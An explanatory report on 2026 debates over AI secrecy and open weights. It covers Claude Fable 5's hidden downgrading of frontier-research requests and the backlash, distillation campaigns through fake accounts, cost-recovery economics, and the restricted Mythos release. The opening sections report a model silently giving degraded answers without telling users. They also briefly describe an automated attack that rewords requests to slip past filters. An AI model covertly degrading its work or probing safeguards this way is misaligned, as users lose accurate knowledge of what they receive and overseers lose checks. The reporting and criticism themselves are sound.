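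Critics found the passage within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world in his own profession, and he thought the measure had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He also asked why the company hadn't used a visible filter, as it already did for other subjects.

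Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the hidden degradation "shockingly hostile". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Ball also thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype designed to justify monopoly. This would be harmful if it led people to ignore true warnings. Researchers also feared they had paid for a model that didn't do what they expected, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

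Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic gave way. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." The next day the company rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. The restriction remained, but users of Anthropic's apps who made restricted requests would now get an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice saying so. On the API, Anthropic would block these requests and give a reason, and customers could choose to have Opus answer automatically instead.

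### Why Anthropic hid the restriction

Anthropic explained the secrecy when it apologized, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent users, so Anthropic could release Fable sooner.

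The technical part of this explanation is plausible. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had recently published an automated attack that keeps altering a request, using each block as a clue to the next attempt. Hidden degradation deprives the attacker of that clue. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hiding a safeguard works so well, Anthropic used visible ones against hacking and biological weapons, where mistakes matter more. Perhaps it already had visible filters for those subjects and didn't want to delay the release to build another.

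An Anthropic spokesperson also gave a new reason for the restriction itself, saying the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The original passage mentioned chip design but not foreign adversaries. The new reason may be true, but it is less convincing because Anthropic gave it only after an outcry.

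Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major model, thinks Anthropic was entitled to keep competitors from using Fable to build frontier models. But in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he argues that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake, because fear of it would affect far more requests than the restriction itself. If Anthropic interfered with 0.03% of requests, people might worry about 3% of them, and every odd answer about machine learning would look like possible sabotage. He thinks visibly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less damage. His 3% is an illustration, but some researchers did react this way. The *Silent safeguards* essay describes friends in AI safety who could not tell whether their own projects counted as frontier development and hesitated to use Fable at all.

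Users also cannot report a filter's mistakes if they cannot see them. Anthropic's filters had often blocked harmless requests, and complaints had helped the company improve them. Hiding the filter would stop those complaints and let Anthropic widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. A reader who commented on the essay after the reversal had been switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published paper, and said the work was good enough that they would have missed the switch without the notice.

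The Pentagon had a related worry, and earlier in 2026 it had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude without restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Stratechery argues that the hidden safeguard confirmed some of the critics' worst fears, because Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to secretly change its models to suit its own policies.

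### What remained after the reversal

Disclosure satisfied some critics. According to Mowshowitz, Ball regretted the episode but thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over restricted access. He still regarded the restriction as a sign of concentrated power, and he wanted Anthropic to give academics and nonprofit researchers a version without the safeguards.

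Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, thought it dangerous for Anthropic to use its best model to advance its own AI research while preventing others from doing the same, a problem that notices would not fix. He proposed the opposite rule, under which the company with the leading model would not use it for frontier research and everyone else could.

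Visible filters also irritated users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after Fable's release, but not on a later attempt. Mowshowitz estimated that around 5% of ordinary queries were downgraded across all the restricted subjects. He thought this acceptable because the realistic alternative was no public access to a model this strong.

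Concealment therefore made the anger worse, and the first thing many critics asked for was disclosure. But these critics were unusual. Most build, study or write about AI models, and they had read a technical document, or heard about it, within a day of its publication. Not every specialist objected, either. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, mostly praised Fable's abilities. Some of the anger also predated Fable, and Ball thought the affair had revived the coalition that fought SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

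The critics learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it in its own system card. If the company had written nothing, it might have avoided the outcry. Other developers could conclude that they should be more open with their customers, or that they should put less in writing.

### The wider backlash

Three days after Fable's release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from Americans, so it shut the model off for everyone, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*. The company restored access on 1 July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Fable Is Back*. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI educator Andrew Ng wrote that Anthropic and the government had both demonstrated their power to restrict what others do with frontier models. He thought this was speeding up efforts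 by businesses and countries to obtain AI that nobody else can switch off.

By late July the Wall Street Journal had reported a general loss of trust in Anthropic among startup founders, software executives and researchers. Its article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, also described a protest in downtown San Francisco in favour of open weights. The chief executive of Hugging Face co-hosted the protest, and many attendees feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would together control the market. "The frontier labs are hoarding intelligence," said Mahesh Lambe, an AI researcher who took part.

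Of the several grievances in the Journal's report, only the complaint about Fable's hidden degradation was plainly about secrecy. The refusals that replaced the degradation were visible, and researchers disliked them because Anthropic was deciding what they could work on.

Anthropic also announced openly that it would keep the data of everyone who used Fable for 30 days to help it detect misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that this overrode earlier agreements to keep no data. Companies that handle sensitive information objected because they wanted to protect their own secrets. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that staff could not read the retained conversations. But Forrester lists "human access logged" among the terms, which suggests that someone can read them in some circumstances. Customers cannot inspect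 Anthropic's systems to find out, so secrecy adds to a dispute that began over data retention.

The quarrel over competing products began in April, when Anthropic released Claude Design, which some people saw as a rival to the design software made by its partner Figma. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic hadn't been "consistently candid", according to people who heard him. Sarah Sachs, head of AI at the software company Notion, said that some companies "might have been overly trusting". Some founders then turned to cheaper open-weight models because they were afraid their supplier could take their customers. Their complaints were also partly about secrecy, but most companies keep unreleased products secret, including from their partners.

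The dispute over open weights is mainly about policy. In his reply to the July open letter, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that authoritarian governments would catch up with the United States in AI. Critics, including some officials in the Trump administration, thought Anthropic was trying to hinder cheaper competitors before it sold shares to the public. Secrecy also plays a small part. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight developers with administration officials, and outsiders cannot know exactly what the companies asked for.

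Most of these grievances come from depending on a model that runs on someone else's computers. Fuller disclosure by Anthropic would not end that dependence or give customers control of their data.

Other protesters in San Francisco wanted something close to the opposite of open weights. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that about 400 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. The organisers' only demand was that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing frontier development if the others did the same. Marchers complained of job losses, rising rents, environmental damage and the risk of human extinction. Organisers of a smaller march on 17 September called for a pause and an international treaty, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). People who want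 to halt frontier development have little reason to want its products in more hands. The September march also took place during a debate that followed OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, so people had a new worry because the company had been open.

### Training on other people's work

Some critics also find it unfair that AI companies trained their models on other people's text, usually without paying, and now object when competitors train on the models' answers. Mark Suman, who runs the AI startup Maple, told the Journal it was odd that Anthropic opposed distillation after it had "distill[ed] the entire Internet without paying royalties". Kotlikov wrote in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic built its models "by ingesting the open internet" and then spent two years treating anyone who did the same to its outputs as a thief.

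Anthropic answers the two halves of the complaint separately. On training data, it says in its system card that the crawler it uses to collect web pages obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. It says the crawler also skips pages that require a password or login and identifies itself so that owners can see when it has visited. On copying, Anthropic points to its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models. Amodei has asked policymakers to act against "industrial-scale distillation", which he presents as a matter of national security as well as property.

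Together, these answers amount to a claim that Anthropic respects the stated wishes of website owners, while distillers ignore Anthropic's. If this is true, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker. But website owners have to know about the file and use it, whereas Anthropic's customers must accept its terms before they start. Many writers also publish on websites they do not control. Suman's point about royalties also stands, because permission to read a page does not settle whether its owner should be paid when it is used in a commercial product.

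Outsiders can verify only part of Anthropic's account of its training data. Website owners can look for the crawler in their own records, but the company also trained Fable on "public and private datasets" that it does not name there. Lambert similarly complains that Anthropic has not published enough facts about distillation by Chinese companies for its accusations to be fully believable. A list of training sources would let writers check whether a company had kept to its own rules. Some would also learn for the first time that the company had used their work, which might make them angrier.

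## The argument that developers need secrecy to recover their investment

Critics of secrecy assume that someone will keep paying to build frontier models. Defenders reply that companies pay because they expect to sell what they build, and that nobody can charge much for a model everyone already has. OpenAI cited competition as one reason for withholding details of GPT-4.

### A large cost paid once

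A company pays to train a model before it has any customers, and training costs the same however many people use the model. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. If the company published them on the day of release, any firm with enough computers could sell access to the same model at a price that covered only the cost of running it. The company would have to match that price and would earn nothing towards the cost of training.

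How much of its investment a developer recovers can depend on how long rivals take to match its model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month, after running costs, until a rival matches it. Competition then pushes the price down to running cost, and the model earns nothing more. The developer breaks even if no rival matches the model for five months. If a rival catches up after three months, the developer has earned only $600 million and loses $400 million overall. A company that expected this would not train the model.

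The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) estimated hundreds of millions of dollars for 2026 models and $1 billion to $3 billion for late-2027 models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that hardware accounts for 47 to 67% of development costs, research staff for 29 to 49%, and energy for the small remainder.

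The best-known estimate, also from Epoch AI, is that the cost of the final training run has multiplied by 2.4 a year since 2016 and by 3.5 a year since 2020. More recent figures point to slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling every year. All these numbers are outsiders' estimates because developers seldom publish their own, which makes it harder to check the main argument for secrecy.

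The final training run is also only a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of this went into the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. The proportion was 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax, both of which spent far less. If the $1 billion in the invented example were only a tenth of the true cost, the developer would need 50 months before competitors matched its model, instead of five. The real figure is lower than 50, since much of the research also serves later models, but it is probably higher than five.

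This breakdown also helps show which secrets are worth keeping. A rival that knows which ideas worked can skip most of the failed experiments, so a developer's methods may be worth more to it than the weights of any single model. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore use a larger share of their computing on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

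Rivals catch up eventually even if nothing leaks, because chips and methods improve. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that in 2026 a developer could rebuild a 2023 model for under $10 million, even if the original cost tens of millions to train. Secrecy can only prolong a developer's lead, so the argument for it depends on how long the lead lasts and how much the developer earns in that time. The investment developers need to recover is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

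### Copying a model through its answers

Withholding the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a rival can sign up as a customer and train its own model on the closed model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model against its owner's terms.

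Distillation can be very cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But distillation depends on an existing model, so it cannot push the frontier forward by itself. It mostly helps followers catch up sooner, which leaves the leader fewer months to earn back its costs.

In February 2026 OpenAI warned American lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, according to iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 3.4 million to Moonshot, leaving a small share to DeepSeek,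 the best known of the three.

Anthropic said it traced the campaigns through linked internet addresses, the technical details attached to each request, and traffic concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. It also said MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary customer might switch as quickly, but would not use thousands of fake accounts. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is good evidence that MiniMax was collecting answers systematically, though outsiders cannot inspect the records.

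The evidence on how much the copying helped is much thinner. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not say precisely how large they were. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

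The American government took the companies' side. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo on 23 April accusing groups based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July, officials said Moonshot had distilled its new model, Kimi K3, from Anthropic's Fable 5. The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of sanctions and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms had illegally used advanced American chips.

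Even if the July accusation is true, Fable's answers could have shaped only the later stages of K3's training. The first stage alone takes weeks or months, and because of the shutdown in June, the public had been able to use Fable for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot might have learned more from the older Claude models in Anthropic's February complaint. The requests that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot concentrated on coding, tool use and long tasks, which were also K3's strongest areas, but every developer is trying to improve at those.

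On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless, that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

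By mid-October Washington had not put any of the companies on its Entity List for distilling models. The list restricts American exports to the organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic was using technical defences instead. It had stopped users from altering the earlier part of a conversation, because doing so could expose the model's reasoning. Such defences also take options away from honest customers, which can make closed models harder to build on.

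Distillation may not be able to reproduce a frontier model. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that small errors accumulate over long tasks. If a student model has a chance ε of departing from its teacher model's path at each step, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. When ε is 1%, this is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for 100. A student that has seen only the teacher's path has no examples of how to get back to it. The teacher can usually recover because its developer trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for good results.

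Klein believes the opposite, that companies increasingly stay ahead through reinforcement learning and that distillation lets others extract its benefits. Taboga treats the question as open, and notes that a student model may come close to its teacher's test scores but be unable to recover from its own mistakes. Developers also make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. Keeping the weights secret protects less of the investment than defenders suppose if distillation works as well as Anthropic fears. If it works badly, secrecy does protect the investment, and the accusations exaggerate the loss.

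### When forced openness raises the price

A law requiring developers to open their models might also hurt the people who build on them. Xu, Wang and colleagues argue this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), using a mathematical theory that covers two periods and three companies. A developer owns an AI model, sets a fee for each unit of use and decides how open to make the model. Openness here includes anything that makes the model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. An app maker pays the fee and spends money adapting the model to its product. In the second period a rival offers a similar AI model at a low fee, and the app maker chooses between them.

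Openness helps the developer at first because it makes adaptation cheaper, so the app maker adapts the model more and people use the app more. But published tools and technical details also make the rival's model easier to adapt later. The app maker's experience with the first model's quirks protects the developer, because in the basic version of the theory none of it carries over to another model.

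Let η be the developer's openness in the first period, *Q* the amount of adaptation the app maker does in that period, and *k* the strength of learning. In the second period, the app maker's experience divides its cost of adapting the developer's model by 1 + *kQ*, while the published material divides its cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η. If the two companies' other terms are the same, the app maker stays with the developer when *kQ* is at least η.

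If each unit of use brings the app maker revenue θ and costs it a fee *w*, and *c* is the basic cost of adaptation, its most profitable amount of adaptation is *Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*)/2*c*. A lower fee therefore produces more adaptation, more experience and a more loyal customer.

The developer has three sensible strategies, and which one is most profitable depends on learning. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with θ = 5, *c* = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas give these results.

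| Strategy | Strength of learning (*k*) | First-period fee | First-period openness | App maker's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer anyway, so it publishes everything and charges as much as it can while it is the only supplier (Harvest). When learning is stronger, the customer is worth keeping, and the developer publishes less to give its rival less help (Defend). When learning is stronger still, the developer does better by charging little and publishing a lot, because heavy early use ties the customer to the model (Dominate).

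Suppose a law requires full openness. A developer using Harvest is already fully open, so nothing changes. One using Defend must publish more but keeps the same fee, and society gains. One using Dominate can no longer keep its customer, because the published material makes the rival too attractive. It then has no reason to offer a low fee and switches to Harvest. The table shows the results for *k* = 0.26.

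| | Developer chooses freely | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Adaptation in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Adaptation in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The law makes building easier in the second period, but the higher fee reduces building so much in the first that total welfare, the profit of all three companies plus the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

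The trap is a weak defence of today's closed developers. With these numbers, it occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, where the developer already chooses more than nine-tenths of the maximum openness. A company that withholds most of what it could publish seems closer to Defend, where the theory predicts that forced openness does good. Different numbers would move these boundaries, and nobody has measured *k* for a real company.

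The trap can also disappear if the app maker can take some of its experience to the rival's model. The app maker is then harder to keep, so the developer has less reason to offer the low fee that the law would eliminate. Krikorian's advice to keep records in a portable form would make this easier. With the illustrative numbers, the trap also disappears if the published material gives the rival little enough help.

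The theory assumes that both AI models already exist and are about equally good, so it cannot show whether openness would stop companies from training frontier models. The trap is a separate objection to compulsory openness, which concerns prices rather than investment.

### Why some companies give their weights away

Many profit-seeking companies publish good models and usually earn their money elsewhere, so not every developer has to sell access to recover its costs. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major releases and found that a model scoring 10 points higher than the best open model on a 100-point test was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. The study also found that large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other businesses to publish a given model.

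Habibi explains this by the number of products a company can put AI into. A small company with few products does better by selling access. A large one gains when outsiders improve its model, because the improvements make all its products better. If a company owned nearly all the products that could use AI, outside help would add little and it would have less reason to publish. Meta's behaviour in 2023 fits the middle case. Zuckerberg did not expect much near-term revenue from Llama but wanted to build the technology into every Meta product.

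Taboga finds a precedent in the free software of the 1990s. Established software companies saw it as a threat to their existence, but many later made money from it. Microsoft came to support the free operating system Linux on its cloud service, Amazon sold access to free databases that others had written, and Oracle bought the company behind MySQL, a free competitor to its own main product. Profits moved from the software to hosting, support and integration. Nvidia and Microsoft are in a similar position with AI, since free models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. But volunteers wrote much of the free software, while an open-weight frontier model needs a company willing to pay for an expensive training run.

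Chinese developers have gone furthest with this approach. Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* explains that the main Chinese vendors use open weights to attract customers and then charge them for computing. Epoch AI calculates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The two groups differ in many ways besides openness, but some Chinese companies have begun to close their best models. In April 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai each announced new models without publishing the weights, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says this is because the teams need to make money.

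Meta and OpenAI now both sell their strongest models and give away weaker ones, although Meta started by publishing Llama and OpenAI spent years keeping its leading models closed. Their choices support keeping the newest model secret much more than keeping older ones secret. But an older model may still have some commercial value. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting cheaper models to businesses that didn't need the best, and a free model of similar quality would compete with those.

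Closed developers can also keep earning money after an open model catches up. Taboga describes the weights as only one part of the service customers buy. Customers also pay for reliable computers, connections to their other software, and a supplier they can sue. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because it did not have enough computers to serve them.

According to Taboga's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of its traffic to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period their traffic grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, and profit may not have grown with traffic, because prices per token may have fallen. But these developers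 did not lose their business when good open models arrived.

This weakens the invented example's assumption that earnings stop as soon as a rival catches up. Suppose a rival matches the developer after three months, but the developer still earns $50 million a month. It then recovers the remaining $400 million in eight more months and breaks even after 11 months, whereas in the original example it never does. The case for secrecy is strongest for companies that sell little except access to a model, and weakest for those with a cloud service or many loyal customers.

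### How investors reacted to open models

Share prices are a rough guide to how investors think an open model will affect other companies' profits. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025, after DeepSeek published its R1 model that month. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on computing for the final training of the underlying model, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. Investors evidently feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, though analysts later questioned DeepSeek's figures, which left out earlier research. Nvidia's revenue still rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

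Kimi K3 was a closer test of the cost-recovery argument, because it came near the frontier and Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. In Taboga's comparison, other Chinese developers of open models lost the most between 15 and 17 July 2026. Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) lost 35% and MiniMax 17%. Contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet publicly traded, fell by 5% and 1.8%.

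Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science, complained that same month that American models "take a detour to China, where they lose all their value". Investors did not behave as though they agreed, but few people trade these contracts, and the same days brought company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. K3 also ran at less than half the speed of Fable 5 and cost only 29% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standard set of tests, so it was not a free copy of a leading American model.

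Björkegren studied government bonds around the release of 23 open and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025. In the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the interest rate on long-term American bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points if the model was closed and rose by about the same amount if it was open. Neither the model's quality nor, for open models, whether it came from China made a clear difference.

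The pattern is hard to interpret. Rates might rise because businesses borrow more to buy their own computers after an open release, or because investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of disaster. The result also depends on release dates being unrelated to other news that moves the bond market, and in some tests Björkegren could not clearly separate the rise around open models from the existing trend. Shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI seemed to do worse around open releases, as the cost-recovery argument implies, but the data were too noisy for a confident conclusion.

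## The argument that secrecy protects the public from misuse

Closed developers also say they withhold their models to protect the public. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank's security staff or a thief, and a company that publishes the model's weights can no longer choose who uses it. This argument doesn't depend on profit, so it would apply equally to a government-funded frontier model.

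### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), open-weight models differ from closed ones in that more people can get them, adapt them and run them on their own computers, while their developers can no longer withdraw them or see how people use them.

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. When the American government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could turn the model off. Z.ai could not do the same with its open-weight model GLM-5.2, because anyone may have kept a copy. A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later.

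A closed developer can also look for suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them. The method is imperfect, since the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese companies had already collected millions of answers from Claude.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. People who run their own copy of the model can leave out the filters, and further training can weaken the refusals.

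The misuse argument concerns model weights, but it may also justify hiding some training methods, which another developer could use to build an equally strong model with no safeguards. It gives companies little reason to hide where their training data came from or how they decided on their safety rules.

### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Anthropic published a statement on open weights by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter supporting them. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

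His main worry is that an authoritarian government could build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights. He wrote that the most dangerous one might be a model that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry.

His lesser worry is that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models" here, because developers can hardly restrict or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would only protect American AI companies from competition, because attackers are unlikely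 to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. The testing would have to be global to work, and he thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

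Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition for some uses. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted testing to settle whether open models are riskier. In August he added that good rules could "leave room for open-weights models" and limit the power of frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

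Some people did not believe Amodei. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic was lobbying to hamstring Chinese rivals, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Amodei denied it, and his proposals, on paper, treat open and closed models alike.

In practice, the rules would probably burden open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters or restrict who uses it. The developer of an open model has to change the weights or not publish them. The measures on chips and distillation would fall mainly on Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models. Anthropic could therefore sincerely oppose a ban and still gain from rules that leave fewer strong open models to compete with. The rules could still be right, since a model that would help someone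 start a pandemic should not be published, regardless of who profits.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The clearest example of a company withholding a model for safety's sake is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Over a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its strength in coding and reasoning.

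Anthropic described three of them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement.

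Outside testing supported the company's description. Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. It also said it needed better safeguards before releasing a model this strong to everyone. Simon Willison, a programmer who later criticised Anthropic's refusals in Fable 5, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*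 (2026) that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

Those without access were mostly banks and European governments. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named, though Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley soon said they had access too. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, some banks without access asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Senior European sources knew of no European bank with access. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to limit access for now.

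Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have technology like Anthropic's Mythos "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). When the European Parliament held a hearing on Mythos in May, Anthropic did not attend, citing short notice. A Dutch member, Kim van Sparrentak, called this "extremely worrying", Banking Exchange reported in *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*.

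Anthropic then agreed to give Mythos access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA had waited two months for permission, and the arrangement lasted less than three weeks. It lost access because of the American export order in June, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

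By June, Anthropic's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the strongest tools. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This head start would help defenders a lot if they used it to repair their software, but Anthropic wrote that checking and fixing the flaws had become slower than finding them.

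In the same post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later. The company may have finished the work by then, or it may have accepted more risk than the post implied, and outsiders could not tell which.

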